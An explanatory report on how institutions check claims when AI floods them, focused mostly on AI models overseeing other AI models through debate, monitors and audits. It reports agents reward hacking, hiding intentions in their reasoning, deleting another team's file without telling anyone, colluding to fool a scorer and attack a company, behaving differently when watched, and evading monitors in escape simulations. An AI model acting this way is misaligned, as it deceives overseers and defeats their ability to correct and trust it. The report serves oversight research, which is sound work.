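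Quotas cost claimants no money. In October 2026, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not they used AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, says he wants people to finish each change properly before sending more. It is too early to know whether quality has improved. The limit makes productive contributors wait, and dishonest ones can get around it by opening a second account.

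### Verified identity and trusted authors

Checking identity makes quotas and bans harder to evade. The IRS uses identity checks to stop thieves from collecting other people's refunds, but the checks cause delays for millions of honest taxpayers. They also shut out people without the right documents, and may deter a researcher who wants to report a flaw without an employer finding out. Whoever runs the checks must also protect the documents they collect. Email filters avoid some of these problems by relying on a sender's past behavior, which doesn't require a legal name.

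Schneier and Sanders expect outlets that want only human writing to accept work only from authors they trust, because knowing who sent a story doesn't show who wrote it. Wild House Publishing (2026), a small press, reports that some editors have already moved in that direction but gives no figures.

A trusted list greatly reduces how much editors have to read, but new writers can't get onto it by sending a good story. Clarkesworld has refused to adopt one and buys stories only through open submissions, because it wants new authors and translations (CLMP's *Clarkesworld Magazine*). It has so far stayed open for more than three years without the restriction that Schneier and Sanders think will be necessary.

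### Signed photographs and records from the source

A checker can ask for proof of where a photograph came from. A camera can calculate a short code from an image and details such as the time and place, then sign the code with a secret key stored in the device. If anyone later changes the image, the code no longer matches. An insurer could then trust the date on a photograph of a dented car much more than ordinary metadata.

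The signature is only as reliable as the camera. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Even a perfect system would sign a photograph of a screen showing somebody else's car. An insurer that required signatures would turn away people with older phones and make honest claimants reveal when and where they took each picture.

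Institutions often do better to get the facts from someone other than the claimant, as tax offices do when they collect wage statements from employers. Freelancer.com keeps its own record of the jobs each worker has completed, and workers can't use an LLM to improve it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the platform gave more weight to this record once AI had made cover letters less informative. They found no evidence that the change affected wages or how often employers and workers matched.

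That is more reassuring than Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but it covers only six months, and who gets hired could have changed even though the totals held steady. Work history may also be a poor substitute, since reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability in Galdin and Silbert's estimates. Relying on history is hardest on people who have never had a job on the platform, and they sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release.

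Employers could instead offer short paid trials, which test applicants' work directly, as oral exams test students' knowledge. Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that encourage such trials. But a trial costs far more than reading a letter, so an employer with 63 applicants still has to decide who gets a trial.

### Closing the channel

An institution can survive without reliably detecting bad submissions, but the alternatives usually make it less open or reduce claimants' privacy. Closing the submission channel reduces openness the most, and it may be the only quick way to give overworked staff a rest. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, after months of receiving more than one a day. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that anyone who found an emergency would have to wait until August.

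Customers with paid support contracts were exempt from the closure. For that month, curl in effect charged people to report flaws, which it had refused to do in January. The closure didn't reduce the number of undiscovered flaws, and by late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day.

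## What do experiments show when one AI checks another?

A company that has AI write its software can't close its channel for submissions as curl did, because the submissions are the work it wants done. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, may produce more code overnight than its engineers could read in a month, and some of that code may be too difficult for the engineers to judge. The company can have a second AI model check the agents' work and rely on that model's verdict. This is AI oversight, with the agent as the claimant and the second model as the checker.

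The checker can judge finished work, or watch an agent and block an action before it does harm. It is now typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### When the checker is the weaker model

A developer's newest model is often its most capable, so the only models it trusts enough to act as checkers may be weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much this matters. They had LLMs play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it, and they rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the attacker's rating is H and the overseer's is G, the overseer's chance of winning is

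1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the overseer and the attacker have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if the attacker is rated 200 points higher, and 9% if the attacker is rated 400 points higher.

The researchers rated each model separately at attacking and overseeing in each game, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. If overseeing skill rises faster with general ability than attacking skill does, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

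| Game | Overseer's task | Skill that general ability raises more | Overseer's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseeing | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two answers after models argue for each | Overseeing | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Evading | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI company's model from escaping in a role-play | Overseeing | 9.4% |

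A judge who picked answers at random would be right 50% of the time in debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it works better.

The success rates come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, not from counts of games won. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers in the games actually played. The 10% therefore presumably describes attackers stronger than any in the experiment. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

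A developer could try to close a large gap in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a game favors the overseer by 400 points when both models have the same general ability, and the model to be overseen is 800 points above the trusted one. By the formula above, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each step succeeds half the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise this to 33%, but eight lower it to 27% because there are more chances to fail. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

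These calculations treat each step as independent. In practice, a model that evaded its overseer would be judging the next model, and might misjudge it on purpose. Even if the steps were independent, the risk would accumulate. If each new generation of models has a 10% chance of defeating oversight and a single failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure falls below half by the seventh generation.

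### Debates and answers that are easier to check

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognize it when a rival points it out. Researchers have therefore compared debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In 2023 experiments with human judges, many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

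*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker LLMs as judges of stronger ones in both debate and consultancy. The judges did better with debate, and there was some evidence that their accuracy rose as the debaters became more capable. But consultancy was easy to beat because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate wasn't clearly better than letting the judge answer alone, and where the debaters could see an article containing the answer, judges did worse with debate than when they were given the article.

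Engels and colleagues based their debate game on this design and compared many more judges. On three of the four question sets, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. We would expect the debaters' ability to matter little when both improve together, since one argues for the truth and the other against it. The advantage would disappear if the two debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues didn't test. Theorists have proved guarantees against dishonest debaters, but under conditions that a real deployment may not meet.

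Another approach is to train models to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small "verifier" to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained a "helpful" solver to produce correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one to produce wrong solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds of training, the helpful solver became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

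The researchers then gave the solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful solver's work more accurately and the sneaky solver's work less accurately. Whether such training helps depends on how often the solver is trying to deceive. For example, if training raised people's accuracy from 80% to 90% on helpful solutions and lowered it from 70% to 50% on sneaky ones, they would make fewer mistakes overall only if less than a third of the solutions were sneaky.

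### How often AI agents cheat

In the debate and solver experiments, researchers told or trained some models to argue for wrong answers. Agents also cheat without being told to. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer.

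The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

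| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

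Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, with three versions of the instructions. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions seemed to increase cheating in four models.

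People often learn about such cheating from another AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a review by the coding company Cursor in which an AI auditor read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

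AISI also used an LLM to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It checked the LLM against examples of cheating that people had identified, and it treats its published rates as minimums because the LLM may have missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested had cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time, so a checker can't rely on asking them.

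### Cheating that spreads after a checker rejects it

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether a checker can contain cheating by rejecting it, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

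Some agents also saw a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results come from several of the experiments, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
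| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest agent | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, though this shows little about how it treats honest work. Yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether it would help to remove rejected cheats from the shared record. Removing them seems an obvious and easy precaution.

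Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when told in one extra sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and they did not see that sentence. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after, so the order in which agents hear from the checker and from each other matters.

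Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the problem, which an average across problems would hide.

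About 80% of the agents in the experiments were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so these results don't establish that one company's models are immune. The experiments planted the first cheat in most cases and made honest success impossible, which probably makes cheating more tempting than in ordinary work.

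Agents have also cooperated to cheat outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how they worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. A check designed on the assumption that each agent cares only about its own score would not account for this behavior.

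### Can a checker rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat before anything suspicious appears in the result. Researchers measure how useful it is by giving a monitor the reasoning without the final answer. In one test that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses, a model receives a question and a hint about the answer, and the monitor must determine from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the model.

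In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalizing models in training whenever their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. According to Vaid's summary of the results, a monitor that read the reasoning could detect reward hacking in coding tasks. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the models hard on it, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intentions.

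A developer can avoid that mistake by not training on the monitor's verdicts, but this may not be enough. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned to conceal their reasoning when training penalized only their final actions, and kept doing so on new tasks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning can also become harder to monitor when rewards don't match what the developer wants. The same can happen when the system that grades the model's answers is accidentally shown its reasoning.

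Newer models may also need less written reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that it did no other reasoning.

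AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when asked to, though they struggle to keep doing so over very long texts. In simulations where AISI told models to break out of a restricted environment, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

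These results show what models can do on request, and AISI has no figures on how often they conceal things in ordinary use. Evidence from real incidents is more reassuring. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior and have left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overstepping and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident in the collection. However, the collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

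Developers could at least make it easier to see when monitoring stops working. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators worsened together, the one earliest in the chain would suggest where the problem started.

### How these tests differ from real oversight

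The experiments use the kinds of models that companies rely on, and some of the tasks, such as reviewing code, closely resemble real work. As in real work, the checker often sees only part of what the other model knows or did. But the researchers usually know the right answer, so they can tell when the checker is wrong, while a company that uses AI oversight because nobody can judge the work may never find out.

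Another difference is that Engels and colleagues told models to deceive, and a model following instructions may not behave like one that training has made deceptive. A prompted attacker might be less skillful because it has had no practice, or more persistent than a model that cheats only when it sees an easy opportunity. The cheating rates from Gray Swan and AISI avoid this problem because nobody told those models to cheat, but the rates don't measure how hard a model would work to avoid being caught.

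Models may also behave differently when they think someone is checking. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, exploits a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently when a monitor was present. A model that recognizes a test could therefore look more honest in it than it would be in real work, so a low cheating rate would be least informative for the models that are best at telling tests from real work.

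Most of the tests also end with the checker's verdict, but in real oversight someone still has to act on it. In one OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

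## Do the patterns found in fraud carry over to AI overseeing AI?

Insurers and AI developers both have far more to check than their staff can read, so both rely on detectors and examine a few cases more closely. Much of what is true of insurance claims should therefore apply to AI oversight. But punishment deters fraud largely because people fear it, and it is unclear whether AI models have anything like that fear. An insurer can also tolerate some undetected fraud, while a single harmful action by a powerful AI system could be a disaster.

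### Which terms of the inspection game have a counterpart

Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's theory of crime to AI training. A "solver" that writes programs takes the role of the cheat, and an "auditor" that looks for bugs takes that of the inspector. The table extends their comparison to AI agents already in use. Its last column is an inference that they didn't test.

| Term | Insurance claim | AI agent | Clear counterpart? |
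|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | The payout | Reward in training; in use, progress toward whatever the model pursues | In training, yes; in use, uncertain |
| Penalty | Prosecution, lost cover | Lower reward in training; in use, lost access or shutdown | In training, yes; in use, uncertain |
| Cost of faking | Time and skill | Extra computation to disguise the work | Weak, because the developer pays for the computation |
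| Cost of checking | Investigators' time | Computation and staff time | Yes |
| Chance that a check reveals the truth | Quality of the audit | Quality of the checker | Yes, but hard to measure if nobody knows the right answer |
| Loss from a miss | Size of the claim | Anything from a wasted hour to a catastrophe | Yes, but with no obvious upper limit |

In training, the developer sets the rewards for both sides, which no insurer can do. In theory, it can choose rewards that produce any equilibrium it wants. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of a small coding model. One copy, the solver, could submit a program or decline, and the other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug. With fixed rewards, about 60% of the solver's responses were still wrong programs at the end of training. When a controller kept switching between eight sets of rewards, that share fell from 62%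 to 29%.

On a separate set of problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with fixed rewards. But it also declined more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run, and a computer could test the programs, so the results are weak evidence about work that nobody can easily check.

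Cheap AI checkers may also ease the insurer's commitment problem, which is that an insurer that finds no fraud is tempted to stop auditing. A developer can leave an automated checker running on everything, but the temptation to stop returns when people have to review what it flags. Agarwal and colleagues point to a remedy from the economics of auditing, which is to plant occasional violations and see whether the monitor reports them.

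### Rare cases, tired reviewers and independent evidence

Serious misbehavior by AI agents seems to be much rarer than insurance fraud. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most about one in 20,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real run triggered the highest severity level. Like counts of detected insurance fraud, these counts exclude anything the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees may also have missed some misbehavior.

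False alarms are a serious problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and one in a million is a harmful attempt. If the checker catches 99% of those attempts and flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it will flag about 10 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones each day. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take more than 100 people working full time. For even one flag in ten to be correct, the checker would have to flag fewer than one in 100,000 harmless actions.

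People who see a thousand false alarms for every real one may start approving flagged cases by habit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that constant requests for approval can lead to fatigue and superficial consent. A company could instead send people only the cases where the AI seems least reliable. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score to select these cases and limits the share of errors that go unaudited. But that limit counts trivial and disastrous errors equally unless the company sets separate limits for them.

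Some audits should also be random, for the same reason tax audits should be. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that if an agent is gaming the system, predictable audits are no better than having none.

Independent evidence matters when AI oversees AI, as it does in fraud. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, the system that took an action may also write the explanation and validation that justify it. A log that the agent can't edit is more like an employer's wage statement, although it shows only what the agent did, not whether the work was good.

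*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested signed logs of every action in a simulated town where AI agents could steal from or attack each other. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, 92% of reports were proved with the logs, compared with 42% with witnesses alone.

It also mattered who kept the log. In one version, the agents belonged to three organizations, and the one running the town cheated. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld 55 false reports it had arranged against innocent agents. When each organization checked the record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the researchers had designed the record system, and these last results follow almost directly from its rules, so they are best read as a demonstration of why the party under inspection shouldn't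 control the evidence.

### Retraining selects behavior and may not deter it

Becker's would-be offender stays honest because he expects to lose by cheating, but training can change a model's behavior whether or not the model expects anything. When Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something, they mean only that training makes the behavior more likely. If a checker catches only some kinds of cheating, training discourages those kinds and rewards the rest.

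Suppose a model does honest work half the time, cheats crudely 40% of the time and cheats subtly 10% of the time. The checker catches 95% of the crude cheating and 20% of the subtle cheating, and passes all honest work. Each round of training makes a behavior more or less common according to how often it passed.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 83% | 88% |
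| Crude cheating | 40% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Subtle cheating | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Share of cheating that the checker catches | 80% | 35% | 21% |

Training has made the model cheat much less, but the checker, which hasn't changed, now misses most of the cheating that remains. Anyone who judged progress by the number of cheats caught would think the problem had almost disappeared.

The outcome is worse on hard tasks, where honest work often fails. If h is the chance that an honest attempt earns the reward and d is the chance that the checker catches a cheat, cheating becomes more common relative to honesty whenever

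1 − d > h

In a toy model of training, honesty spreads if the checker catches more than 10% of cheats when honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, or more than 95% when they succeed 5% of the time. Real training may require a lower catch rate, because an AI punished for crude cheating might become more honest in general, which would reduce subtle cheating too. But the toy model fits the OpenAI experiment in which an AI trained hard against a monitor kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions.

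Once training ends, a penalty may have no effect unless it changes the model, its instructions or what it can do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that fines and prison would not obviously deter AI agents, which don't value money or freedom by default. Designing them to value freedom could give them a reason to resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026), however, argues that an AI can respond to incentives without feeling fear, because an agent that pursues goals will tend to act in ways that achieve them. On this view, losing access to a useful tool could deter an agent as a fine deters a company.

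The simulated town offers some evidence for the pessimists. In one study, an agent instructed to create conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that a typical crime gained an agent 80 points and lost it only about 69 on average, because victims and witnesses reported only a third of crimes. A human criminal who weighed those gains and losses would also have continued. The study also used only one AI model, so it can't show that sanctions never work on AI agents.

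Blocking harmful actions in advance worked much better. When the town's rules blocked every criminal action, agents made 341 attempts in 18 runs and none succeeded. A developer can similarly withhold a tool or a password from an agent, and this works regardless of the agent's goals. But such rules work only for actions that the developer can define beforehand, and they can't detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

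### What a developer can do that an insurer can't

An insurer sees each claim once and can't observe what the claimant is thinking, but a developer can put its model in the same situation hundreds of times and read its internal activity as well as its answers. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time in some situation, 200 reruns have a 98% chance of revealing it. The developer can then retrain the model and replace every copy, while a tax office can't correct all its taxpayers at once.

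These advantages are large but have limits. The developer has to think of the right situation to test, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual. Also, if one copy of the model finds a kind of action that the checker always misses, the other copies may find it too, whereas a forger's trick has to spread from person to person.

The overseen model may also become more capable than its overseer. Tax offices and insurers face some clever cheats, but AI models become much more capable every year and the average claimant doesn't. If checkers don't keep up, audits may eventually reveal the truth so rarely that no number of them would be enough.

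### Shared blind spots and collusion

A second opinion is most useful when the two checkers make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two AI models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

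p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%, or five times as many.

The researchers tested 15 models on five sets of claims. Under one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. Under another method, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut false agreement from 13% to 9%, but only because it was more accurate, and the errors remained just as correlated.

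Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share a mistake. But the method misses consistent errors, such as accepting only the false statement. The tests also used fixed factual claims, so the rates may not apply to checking an agent's actions.

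Adding more checkers built on the same model helps less than it seems. Suppose each checker misses 10% of harmful actions, including 2% that every copy of the model is bound to miss. However many copies are used, together they will still miss at least 2%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which applies the idea of auditor independence to AI, finds the same kind of limit. The problem may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

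Two models might also fail together on purpose. The equivalent in fraud is an inspector who takes bribes. Agarwal and colleagues recall that Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to reward enforcers well enough that collusion wouldn't be worth it. That solution assumes the inspector wants something different from the offender. If an agent and its checker are copies of one model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal, the checker may approve the agent's actions without any bribe or message. A checker from another developer reduces this risk, even if it makes many of the same unintentional mistakes.

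### When 36 misses a year is too many

The agents in the earlier example make about 10 harmful attempts a day, or 3,650 a year. A checker that catches 99% of them misses about 36. If each miss costs $1,000, the company loses about $36,000 a year, and a better checker might not be worth buying. If any one miss could cause a catastrophe, the same checker is far too unreliable. To have a 99% chance of a year without a miss, the company would need a checker that caught about 99.9997% of attempts.

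In the inspection game, an insurer should stop auditing when the next audit would cost more than it saves. This makes sense when losses are small, because the insurer can pay for them out of premiums. It doesn't make sense when a miss could be catastrophic, because a company can't offset a catastrophe with its good years. The 99% figure is also an average, so the checker could still miss every attempt of one kind, and an agent that kept making that kind of attempt could succeed every time.

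Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the tolerable case in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can notice bad behavior and retrain the model before it does serious harm. This depends on how much harm one decision can do and how many decisions the model makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano notes that even when stakes are low, things could get worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

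A developer can make oversight more like insurance by limiting the harm any one action can do. Just as insurers cap automatic payments, a developer can cap an agent's spending, delay its irreversible actions or keep it off the internet. These limits make the agent less useful, so companies competing for customers may be reluctant to impose them.

### Why checking might be easier than doing

A checker that had to redo all the work it checked would need to be as capable as the model it oversees. Debate is the best-known proposal for avoiding this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to defend every part of an argument while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

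Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are among the first million or so whole numbers. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice for the count in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

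Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who reads one side's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

Real AI systems can't play perfectly, and a liar might win because the honest side would need too much computation to respond. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the liar has no limit. In the simplest version, one model writes out all its reasoning, the other points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays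 the same however long the reasoning is.

This result has demanding conditions. The model has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Both models must be able to predict human judgments accurately, and small errors in those judgments mustn't add up to a wrong conclusion. If people are consistently wrong about something, the debate will be wrong too. Irving and colleagues had already worried that judges might favor their existing beliefs, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) takes up this objection.

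Another objection is that a liar can produce an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side is able to find. This has happened in experiments with people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing the opponent's job. Bob, the opponent, now estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice loses.

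The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends on very precise probabilities. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety. Guarantees of this kind are still new, and the researchers had to correct their main theorem after finding a mistake in an earlier version.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) are more doubtful about debate because it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single untrusted model can sometimes prove its answer to a much weaker checker. This works, for example, when a small share of the human judgments behind the answer could be wrong without changing it. Suppose an answer rests on 10,000 judgments and would change only if more than 1% of them were false. If that many were false, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them at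 least 95% of the time. But if a single false judgment could change the answer, the checker might have to look at all 10,000.

Random tax audits work for a similar reason, since no single return affects the total much. The proofs and the fraud models therefore seem to lead to the same conclusion, that checking a small sample can be enough when errors must be common to do harm but is much less useful when a single error can do harm.

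*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might combine debate with a low-stakes setting. Its example is an AI agent that does research in a data center with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, after which the developer resets everything. The developer would have to show that the agent had learned to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent would stay honest in use, and that the remaining errors would be tolerable.

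The researchers didn't think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind, but they were hopeful about further research. One gap, which has no real equivalent in fraud, is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. The researchers had several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.
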